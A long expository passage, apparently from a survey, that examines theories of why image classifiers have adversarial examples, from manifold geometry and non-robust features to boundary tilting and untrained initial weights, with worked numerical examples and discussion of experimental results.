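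If the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, the density is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can thicken the manifold by adding a little noise to each pixel and then apply the theorem to the noisy images. This makes the density finite, but still too high for the guarantee to be useful. For example, if the data lie on a 20-dimensional manifold in the space of CIFAR-10 images and the added noise is at most 8/255, the noisy data cover only about 6% of the available range in each of about 3,050 normal directions. By a rough calculation, $U$ is then so large that the guarantee starts at an L2 distance of about 52, almost the full diagonal of the cube.

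Shafahi and colleagues argue that density matters more than the number of pixels. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the dimension. The smallest change that defeats every possible classifier doubles in length, but so does the image vector, so the digits are fundamentally no more vulnerable. The density rises just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

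Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn the argument round and ask what the existence of a robust classifier implies about the data. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier errs on at most a share $\delta$ of inputs under attacks of L2 size $\epsilon$, then at least one class must have all but a share $\delta$ of its probability in a region with volume at most

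$$C\,e^{-d\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The proof uses the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its surface. Peeling a layer of thickness 0.1 off a ball of radius 1 in 500 dimensions leaves about $10^{-23}$ of its volume. Inputs that are safe from attack must lie in the part that remains.

Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure puts inputs close to mistakes when data are spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead, and measured strong localization in real image classes.

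Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues' second theorem adds a separation condition. If each class lies mostly in its own region and rarely comes within $2\epsilon$ of another class's region, a robust classifier exists. This classifier gives each class's label to the whole tube around that class's region.

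Pal and colleagues illustrate this on a sphere of any dimension. One class surrounds a chosen pole, with distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut separates them. In high dimensions, hardly any of the second class lies near the cut, so an attacker who can move an input by at most 0.01 can succeed on only about 10% of the first class, or 5% of all inputs. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information here because the first class's density is unbounded at the pole. Pal and colleagues prove that robust classifiers exist for such data, but they don't offer a general way to find them.

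*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also treats the sphere theorem as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### What lower test error buys

On the two spheres, the claim that on-manifold robustness is generalization is close to a theorem, because a classifier can keep its mistakes far from typical points only if it makes extremely few of them. But this distance grows very slowly as test error falls. In the Gaussian example, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million roughly doubles the median distance to the nearest mistake at best, and doubling it again would take an error rate of about one in $10^{21}$.

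For real images, the relevant dimension is the intrinsic one, because an on-manifold attacker can move only along the manifold. If images come from about 20 independent normal numbers, in line with the estimates for CIFAR-10, a typical code has a length of only 4.5. A half-space of mistakes containing 1% of the probability is then more than half that length from the average code, and one containing a millionth is more than the full length away. Geometry wouldn't force mistakes to be close to most images, just as the search on the spheres found none in low dimensions.

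A latent-space attack nevertheless fooled Xiao and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network on most images. Either the generator has many more effective dimensions than the data, or the network's mistakes are spread through the manifold much more widely than its error rate requires. In the second case, a classifier could become more robust on the manifold by concentrating the same number of mistakes in fewer places. Fawzi and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is possible. Adversarial training raised the Wide ResNet's test error from 3.9% to 16.0%, but it also increased the distance along the manifold to a different prediction by about 40%.

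## Is robustness to ordinary attacks independent of test error?

Unlike a latent-space attack, PGD doesn't restrict its search to images that a test set might contain, so there is no obvious reason why its success should follow test error. Stutz and colleagues argue that if the network design and training method stay the same, more training data lowers test error but leaves regular attacks about as successful. In places they call regular robustness independent of generalization, but they conclude only that better generalization doesn't reduce robustness.

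### More data, the same weakness

Stutz and colleagues took the networks they had used to compare test error with on-manifold attacks and attacked them on 1,000 test images, using PGD with a budget of 0.3. On FONTS, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the success rate barely changed as test error fell.

A success rate that stays flat as test error changes can be misleading if it is already close to its maximum. In a repeat of the experiment with multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, PGD succeeded on nearly 100% of images whatever the test error. Suppose one network's nearest mistakes are 0.05 away and another's are 0.15 away. At a budget of 0.3, both would appear completely vulnerable, even though the second is three times as robust. But this ceiling probably doesn't fully explain the lack of a trend. Attacks with an L2 budget succeeded less often and still showed no trend, and on CelebA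 the average size of the perturbations led to the same conclusion.

The attack's success rate clearly followed test error only with adversarial training. On FONTS, an adversarially trained network also needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of an ordinarily trained one. Stutz and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold, so the network has to learn to handle seemingly random noise patterns as well as the task itself.

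For a fixed amount of data, adversarial training involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If the training attack stops as soon as the label changes, the network is more accurate but less robust than if the attack runs for all 40 steps. Mixing in on-manifold adversarial examples has a similar effect.

### Training against one attack and facing the other

If regular and on-manifold robustness were the same property, training for one would also provide the other. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples, on latent-space examples and on both, then attacked every network with both kinds of example. The table shows each network's accuracy. Xiao and colleagues reproduce the On-Manifold ImageNet rows from Lin and colleagues.

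| Data | Training | Unaltered images | PGD | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Latent | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
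| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 50.85% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent | 45.21% | 1.21% | 10.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 48.34% | 25.55% | 10.12% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | PGD | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Latent | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
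| On-Manifold ImageNet | Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

In the MNIST rows, test accuracy is a poor predictor of regular robustness when the training method varies. All four networks are within 0.4 percentage points of each other on unaltered digits, but their accuracy under PGD ranges from about 2% to 96%.

Training against one attack gives little protection from the other. PGD training helps slightly against the latent attack, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.41% to 8.51%. Latent training doesn't help against PGD, and on three of the four datasets it makes the network slightly less robust to PGD than ordinary training does. Training on both kinds of example provides most of the robustness that each gives separately, although on On-Manifold ImageNet, accuracy under the latent attack is seven percentage points lower than with latent training alone. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained network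 still misclassifies 71% of the images from the latent attack.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger than off-manifold ones. For ordinarily trained networks, their results support this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST, where PGD is stronger, or on ImageNet, where both attacks fool the network almost every time. Comparisons on adversarially trained networks don't show which attack is stronger, because each attack does better against a network trained on the other. The latent and pixel perturbation budgets also aren't comparable.

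The generator's blurring may account for some of the latent attack's success on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unattacked reconstructions would show how much, but Xiao and colleagues' tables don't include it. On MNIST, by contrast, the generator's digits were probably easier to classify than real ones. The latent-trained network classified 99.66% of digits correctly under a one-step latent attack, compared with 98.63% of real, unaltered digits, and an attack shouldn't make digits easier to classify. Easier digits would help explain why near-perfect robustness to the latent attack didn't improve test accuracy.

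### Wide and narrow directions

The principal-component attack avoids the problems with generators and budgets. Xiao and colleagues tested it on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. An attack limited to the 500 leading components reduced accuracy to 12%, one limited to the 500 trailing components reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%. High-variance directions were more damaging, but the network was also vulnerable along the lowest-variance directions, misclassifying 78% of images when attacked only along those.

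Their figures for an adversarially trained network are less reliable. With 1,000 components, they report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43%, but they attribute the lower figure first to the leading components and then to the trailing ones. The lower figure probably belongs to the leading components, since that fits their conclusion. It also fits an observation in *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* that robust training aligns a network's gradients with a few principal directions of variation. An attack restricted to those directions would then be almost as effective as an unrestricted one.

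The accuracies on unaltered images look swapped too. Xiao and colleagues report 92.14% for the ordinary network and 95.71% for the adversarially trained one, but on CIFAR-100 adversarial training lowered accuracy from 80.34% to 67.18%.

The results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network contain a more serious inconsistency. The network reportedly kept 73.22% accuracy under an unrestricted attack, but less under an attack confined to 1,000 directions. At the same budget, the restricted attack can't do better than the best attack in all 3,072 directions, so either the budgets differed or the unrestricted search missed many adversarial examples. These results therefore can't establish which directions remain dangerous after adversarial training.

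Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on examples from these restricted attacks. On CIFAR-10, training on the 100 leading components raised test accuracy above that of ordinary training, to 96.17%, but didn't make the network more robust. Training on the trailing components didn't improve test accuracy. These results support the view that only training along the manifold improves generalization, as far as high-variance directions can stand in for the manifold. On CIFAR-100, training on the trailing 3,000 components gave a robust accuracy of 42.89%, but it's unclear whether this beat full adversarial training, because the paper gives that baseline as 24.60% in one place and 43.92% in another.

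They also have a theory of why the two kinds of adversarial training protect against different things. Suppose the inputs in one class follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$ along the $i$th principal component. The attacker tries to make an input as unlikely as possible for its class but pays a penalty, with weight $L$, for the length of the change. The best change along component $i$ is

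$$\Delta x_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{L\lambda_i - 1}.$$

The smaller the variance, the larger this change is for an input at a given distance from the mean, because a short step in a narrow direction already makes the input very unlikely. Adversarial training responds by fitting a wider distribution, with its variance multiplied by

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i} + \sqrt{\frac14 + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i}}.$$

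With $L = 4$, a variance of 4 grows by 12% and a variance of 0.5 by 87%. The latent attack differs because the decoder stretches each step in proportion to the data's spread in that direction. If the data lie exactly in the subspace that the decoder covers, training against the latent attack widens every direction in that subspace by the same percentage (46% at $L = 4$) and does not widen any direction outside it.

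Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PGD examples varied more than clean images in the directions where clean images vary least, while latent-space examples varied more in the directions where clean images vary most.

However, the theory leaves out the other class. Its attacker pushes an input away from the average of the input's own class, which may move the input further from the decision boundary. So the theory explains which directions each kind of training covers, but not why the network misclassifies anything.

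### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

PGD training reduced the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images from 91.80% to 80.72%. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a loss is unavoidable for some data.

Their argument uses artificial data with two equally common labels, $+1$ and $-1$. One strong coordinate equals the label 90% of the time, and many weak coordinates are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 100 weak coordinates, each normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them predicts the label poorly, but their average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time.

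An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.6 can shift all the weak coordinates that far towards the other label. They then look exactly like weak coordinates from the other class, so a classifier that uses their average is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong coordinate is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is right 90% of the time with or without an attack, but its ordinary accuracy is almost ten percentage points lower than that of the classifier that uses the average.

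Stutz and colleagues reply that these attacks change the true label. In the example above, a typical shifted input is more than seven million times as likely to have the new label as the old one, even if the strong coordinate still indicates the old label. By their definition, the accurate classifier is right to change its answer, so the input isn't an adversarial example. They accept that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

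The reply works for the artificial data, where the distribution determines the label. But a photograph's label depends on what a person sees in it. If the weak coordinates stand for faint pixel patterns that people don't notice, a person would still give the shifted photograph its original label, so it would count as an adversarial example. The trade-off in Tsipras and colleagues' example could therefore affect real classifiers if photographs contain such patterns.

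Su and colleagues based their case for a trade-off on experiments. In 2018 they compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that accuracy tended to come at the expense of robustness. Stutz and colleagues object that these classifiers differ in design and training, while their own claim concerns a single design with varying amounts of data. Both findings can be true. Someone choosing between published networks should care about Su and colleagues' comparison, and someone deciding whether to collect more data should care about the other. (An earlier comparison by Rozsa, Günther and Boult had found that more accurate networks were more robust.)

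Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, still call the trade-off pervasive. They study it by inserting constant-valued pixels into images, which raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. But the most robust network in Bunzel's RobustBench figures is more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than Xiao and colleagues' ordinarily trained network, so robust training need not reduce accuracy by anything like the 11 percentage points that their network lost.

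*Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, an extended version of the work by Zhang and colleagues, suggests a way to avoid the trade-off. If one part of the adversarial risk comes from steps along the manifold and another from steps perpendicular to it, training might reduce the perpendicular part without hurting accuracy. But reducing both parts wouldn't be enough for a boundary like Zhang and colleagues' example with narrow notches, where slanted steps cause the errors.

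### Learning from wrong labels

Several of the researchers behind the artificial example later tested whether photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call these patterns non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their experiment is the strongest evidence against a clean separation between regular adversarial examples and generalization.

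The experiment starts with an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. The researchers alter each photograph of a dog very slightly, until the network classifies it as a cat, and save it with the label "cat". They alter and relabel cats as birds in the same way, and continue through the other classes. To a person, every label in this training set looks wrong. The researchers then train a new network on the set and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

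If the new network learned only from what people can see, it would label every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero. Only the slight alterations to the training images could teach it the correct labels, and they wouldn't help if they were quirks of the original network with no counterpart in real photographs. According to the blog version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the new network classified 44% of the test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

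So at least some adversarial changes add patterns that also occur in natural images and help to classify them. Responding to these patterns makes a network both accurate and vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis of the result, concludes that these patterns can't be dismissed as overfitting to one training set. They also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since both networks have learned them.

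This may also explain the flat attack success rates that Stutz and colleagues found. Extra data from the same source doesn't train a network to stop using a faint pattern that predicts the label. The network may learn to use the pattern better, which lowers test error but leaves the network vulnerable to attacks on that pattern. A lack of correlation between test error and regular robustness therefore doesn't mean that they have separate causes.

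The experiment doesn't show that the altered photographs lie on the data manifold. A dog with a faint cat pattern may never occur in a real photograph, even if the dog and the pattern each occur separately. But the pattern must vary somewhat across natural images, or it couldn't help classify them. A direction with little variance can therefore still carry information about the label.

Some researchers call such directions off-manifold. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* equates on-manifold directions with high-variance features and off-manifold directions with subtle, low-variance ones. In its account, when the high-variance features can't separate the classes, a network must learn the low-variance ones to be robust, but standard training learns them slowly or incompletely. Strictly speaking, though, a direction in which the data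 vary at all isn't normal to the manifold.

In a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. A network trained on them with the "wrong" labels doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but point out that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. The 44% result doesn't show what share of ordinary PGD examples depends on non-robust features.

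Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain the same experiment differently. Superposition means a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. Suppose a "cat" feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 1,000 other features. Activating each of those by only 0.01 produces a false "cat" activation of 1. If the features correspond to perpendicular directions in the input, the total change has a length of only 0.32.

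On this account, an adversarial change looks like noise because it activates many unrelated features at once. Those features are still useful for real images, which would explain why a second network can learn from them.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and robustness in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the classifier's activations from a few features. Reconstruction was better for the more robust versions of the classifier, which suggests that they had less superposition.

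These experiments make superposition a plausible cause of vulnerability, but they don't test whether it explains the 44%. Even if it does, robustness would not be fully independent of test error, because the second network still learned something that worked on real photographs.

### Generalization over the tube

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell regard robustness, meaning correctness throughout the tube around the data manifold, as a generalization problem. On this view, test error and robust accuracy both measure generalization, but over different sets.

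This view fits both of Stutz and colleagues' results. Ordinary training provides examples only on the manifold, so adding more of them needn't improve a classifier's behavior in the rest of the tube. Adversarial training provides examples inside the tube, and with it the success of regular attacks did follow test error. (How many examples are needed to cover the tube is a separate problem.)

But it stretches the usual meaning of generalization, which is average performance on new data, to cover worst-case performance in a region where data may never fall.

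The shape of the tube also depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the best decision boundaries between two concentric spheres for L2 and L-infinity attacks. As the dimension $d$ grows, the L2 distance from the inner sphere to the best L-infinity boundary shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best L2 boundary stays halfway between the spheres, so no single boundary can be optimal for both kinds of attack.

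Schott and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained against L-infinity attacks, was only 35% accurate under L2 attacks, and they called this overfitting. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree, arguing that the network learned exactly what it was trained to learn and that the L2 attacks tested it on a different tube around the data manifold.

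## Why does a decision boundary pass close to the data in directions the data barely use?

Test accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary the data fall, so the boundary can tilt far towards the data along a direction in which they barely vary before it misclassifies any of them. Tanay and Griffin, who analysed linear classifiers, proposed that this boundary tilting causes the strongest adversarial examples. Later work on small neural networks found a second cause, which is that training leaves the network's random starting weights unchanged in directions that the data don't use at all.

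### A boundary that tilts without losing accuracy

Suppose the points of one class have $x_1 = 1$ and those of the other have $x_1 = -1$. In both classes, $x_2$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and labels the point by the sign of the total. With weights (1, 0), the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$, and every point is at distance 1 from it.

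Now change the weights to (1, 50). A point in the positive class gets a score of $1 + 50x_2$, which is negative only if $x_2$ is below −0.02. That is 20 standard deviations below the mean, so the classifier still labels essentially every point correctly. But the distance from the point (1, 0) to the boundary has fallen to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 50^2}} \approx 0.02.$$

An attacker can cross the boundary by moving the point to about (0.9996, −0.02). Its first coordinate, which determines the true class, has barely changed.

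Larger second weights bring the boundary closer still, until the classifier starts to make errors:

| Second weight | Distance to boundary | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.02 | below $10^{-88}$ |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 430 | 0.0023 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 16% |

So accuracy limits the tilt, but the limit depends on how much the data vary in $x_2$. If they didn't vary at all, the second weight could be any size and the classifier would still make no errors.

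### Why many dimensions aren't enough

Tanay and Griffin proposed this account as an alternative to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. That explanation starts from a linear classifier with $n$ weights of average size $m$. If an attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$, with each change pushing the score the same way, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$. With enough pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the score.

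Tanay and Griffin reply that the score of the unaltered image is also a sum of $n$ terms. If that score also grows in proportion to $n$, the attack has the same relative effect at any image size. They tested this on MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then with the digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, or about 0.16 per pixel in both.

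The number of pixels alone therefore doesn't create the problem. Enlarging a digit mostly repeats information that was already there, so the new pixels add as much to the score as to the attack's effect. If the extra pixels instead varied independently of the weights, their contributions to the score would partly cancel. The score would then grow only as $\sqrt{n}$ while the attack's effect grew as $n$, and the original argument would apply.

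They also constructed a classification problem with no adversarial examples, using images of 10,000 pixels. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. It learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To change the classification of a black-half image, an attacker has to lighten that half past mid-grey, and by then a person would also see the image as closer to the other class.

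Linear classifiers on MNIST have adversarial examples, but the changes are visible smudges that resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. The changes that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise, and linearity doesn't explain this difference.

### Measuring the tilt

The nearest-centroid classifier, the simplest linear classifier for two classes, gives an image the label of whichever class average is closer. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at its midpoint, at a right angle. Tanay and Griffin use this classifier as the baseline, where adversarial examples are weakest. The deviation angle $\delta$ of another linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and the baseline's.

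They define adversarial strength by reflection. Let $i$ and $j$ be the two class averages, and let $i'$ be the mirror image of $i$ on the other side of the boundary. The strength is

$$s = \arctan\left(\frac{\|j - i'\|}{\|i - i'\|}\right).$$

If the reflection lands exactly on $j$, reversing the classifier's score for an average 3 means turning the image into an average 7, and the strength is zero. If the boundary passes very close to $i$, the reflection hardly moves $i$, and the strength approaches 90 degrees.

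The two measures agree whenever the boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages. If the averages are $2R$ apart, then $i$ is $R\cos\delta$ from the boundary, so its reflection is $2R\cos\delta$ from $i$ and $2R\sin\delta$ from $j$. The ratio of the second distance to the first is $\tan\delta$, and the strength is $\delta$. In the example above, $R$ is 1 and the weights are (1, 50), so the deviation angle $\delta$ is 88.9 degrees and the distance to the boundary is $\cos\delta$, or 0.02.

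That example has a wide gap between the classes. Tanay and Griffin also consider a single normally distributed cloud with the boundary running through its centre, where many points lie right beside the boundary. Suppose the cloud's standard deviation along the direction of tilt is $r$ times its standard deviation across the untilted boundary. Increasing the tilt from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ then changes the labels of a share

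$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan(r\tan\theta_2) - \arctan(r\tan\theta_1)\Big]$$

of the points. With $r = 0.001$, going from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of them.

### Overfitting or useful information?

None of this explains why training would produce a tilted boundary. Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples into three types, according to whether the tilt improves accuracy:

- **Type 0** affects the nearest-centroid classifier, which has no tilt.
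- **Type 1** affects classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate linear classifier does. Removing the tilt may cost accuracy.
- **Type 2** affects classifiers that tilt further than that. A less tilted classifier would be at least as accurate.

They suspect that the adversarial examples of deep networks are type 2 and come from overfitting, which means learning accidental features of the training set. To show how this could happen, they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise and kept the labels. No classifier can be expected to get below 2.5% error on new data of this kind, because it can only guess the labels of the noise images and will get about half of them wrong.

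An SVM with regularization, a penalty on large weights, made some training errors and deviated by only 3 degrees. Without regularization, the SVM used a direction that happened to separate the noise images in the training set, so its training error fell to zero and its deviation angle rose to 87 degrees. Its adversarial examples were faint and noise-like, much like those of deep networks, even though the classifier was linear.

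The same thing happened with 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularization over seven settings, the deviation angle rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. Up to that setting, the weight vector mostly used directions in which the digits vary a lot. With weaker regularization, it turned towards directions with little variation, training error approached zero and test error rose.

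Regularization stopped working when they rescaled the data first. One standard method, whitening, stretches every principal component to the same variance. A modest weight on a stretched component corresponds to an enormous weight on the original pixels, so a penalty on the new weights doesn't prevent the tilt. After whitening, the best SVM had a test error of 1.5%, slightly better than before. Its deviation angle was about 90 degrees, and changes with a length of around $10^{-18}$ could fool it. (Rounding errors contributed to this extreme result by creating traces of variance in directions that had none.)

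Overfitting is a doubtful explanation for the tilt in deep networks. If the tilt came from accidental features, more training data should reduce it, but Stutz and colleagues found that regular attacks stayed about as successful as their training sets grew. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on wrongly labelled photographs, and their results suggest that faint patterns carry real information about the label, in which case a tilt can improve accuracy.

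A small change to the first example shows how strong this effect can be. Let the class averages be $(1, 0.003)$ and $(-1, -0.003)$, with standard deviations of 0.5 in $x_1$ and 0.001 in $x_2$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ misclassifies 2.3% of points, and its boundary is 1 from each class average. The best linear classifier weights $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 4 to 3,000 and misclassifies only 0.016% of points, but its boundary is 0.0043 from each class average. Its adversarial examples are type 1, and regularization strong enough to remove them would raise the test error almost 150-fold. Tanay and Griffin accept that type 1 examples can be very strong on some problems.

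### Directions the data never use

In the experiments with 3s and 7s, the SVM never tilted along directions with no variance, such as pixels that are blank in every digit. An SVM's weight vector is a combination of training images, so it has no component in a direction where every image has none. A neural network can have a component in such a direction because it starts from random weights.

Take a network with one layer of $m$ neurons between its input and its output:

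$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The output weights $u_i$ combine the neurons' results, and the sign of $N(x)$ gives the label. The gradient of $N$ with respect to $w_i$ is $u_i x$ when the neuron is active (its weighted sum is positive) and zero otherwise. Every gradient update therefore adds multiples of training inputs to $w_i$.

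If all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, the updates to $w_i$ lie in it too, and the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the subspace never changes. That part has no effect on the training loss, because its dot product with every training input is zero. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the same fact to analyze networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

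The leftover weights can tilt a boundary severely. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and its data lie at 55.4 and −55.4 on a single axis. (An input whose coordinates are all 1 has length 55.4.) Training commonly starts with each weight drawn from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so the 3,071 unused weights have a combined length of about 1. By the time training has brought the scores to 2 and −2, the weight on the data's axis is only 0.036. The boundary is then tilted by almost 88 degrees and is 2 away from the data, whereas it would be 55.4 away without the leftover weights.

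### The theorem for two-layer networks

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a version of this for the network above. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace, that the starting weights have variance $1/d$, and that gradient descent trains only the $w_i$, with the output weights fixed at $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. It places no condition on the number of training points or their arrangement within the subspace.

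Let $\ell$ be the codimension and let $x_0$ be any input in the subspace, whether or not it was in the training set. Let $a$ be the number of active neurons at $x_0$ whose output weights have the opposite sign to the network's answer. If

$$\ell \ge 32\,(m-1)\ln(m^2 d),$$

then with probability at least $1 - 5(me^{-\ell/16} + d^{-1/2})$ there is a change $z$, perpendicular to the subspace, that reverses the network's answer and satisfies

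$$\|z\| \le 8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{a}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}.$$

When the network's output is positive, $z$ is the sum of the untrained parts of the neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum of the untrained parts of the others. In high dimensions these random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a step along $z$ raises the input of every neuron that lowers the output and doesn't raise the input of any neuron that increases it. The direction doesn't depend on $x_0$, so the same one works for every input, apart from its sign and the length of the step.

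The bound matters most when $d$ is large. If the codimension and the number of opposing neurons are fixed fractions of $d$ and $m$, the bound depends only on the size of the network's output. For inputs near the boundary, that output stays small because the training loss almost stops changing once the output reaches around $\ln^2 d$. The length of a typical input grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so the change to the input becomes tiny relative to its length.

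The guarantee is weak for inputs the size of real images. With 3,072 inputs and an intrinsic dimension of 20, the condition on $\ell$ allows at most eight neurons. If two of the eight are active and opposing and the output is 1, the bound on the change is about 45, not far below the length of 55.4 in the earlier example. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof, and they found the same effect in experiments with much wider networks.

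### Smaller starting weights and weight penalties

Since the leftover weights cause the problem, reducing them should help. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta$ and a share $p$ of the neurons is active at $x_0$, Melamed and colleagues show that the length of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace is very likely to be between

$$\beta\sqrt{p\ell/2} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\sqrt{2p\ell}.$$

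The length is between about 0.5 and 1 with the standard $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$, when half the neurons are active and $\ell$ is close to $d$. Reducing $\beta$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ lowers the length to at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

L2 regularization adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. In unused directions, only this penalty changes the weights, multiplying them by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, they halve about every 6,900 steps. Both results concern the gradient at the data point, so they don't rule out a larger change that activates other neurons.

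In their simplest experiment, Melamed and colleagues trained networks on seven points along a diagonal line in a plane. With default settings, the boundary passed close to the line on either side. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding L2 regularization, made the boundary cross the line much more steeply. A five-layer network behaved the same way, even though these experiments trained every layer.

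They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components, so that the data lay exactly in a subspace, and measured how far PGD had to move 200 points to change their labels. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased this distance for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the subspace, but made almost no difference for attacks within it. So in these networks, regular robustness can improve while on-manifold robustness stays almost the same.

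Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights matter only because training stops early. They are correct that if training continues indefinitely, the weights within the subspace grow without limit and the leftover weights become negligible by comparison, but training may never get close to that limit in practice. In the example with 3,072 inputs and a step size of 0.001, the scores reach 2 within a few steps. Moving the boundary halfway out to 55.4 requires scores of 32, which takes about 26 trillion steps because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as the scores grow.

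Haldar and colleagues propose a cause that remains after training converges. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset in directions the main signal doesn't use. All points in a cluster share the same offset and label, so the offset helps predict the label and training gives it some weight. This explanation is closer to Tanay and Griffin's tilt along directions with little variance than to the leftover weights of Melamed and colleagues.

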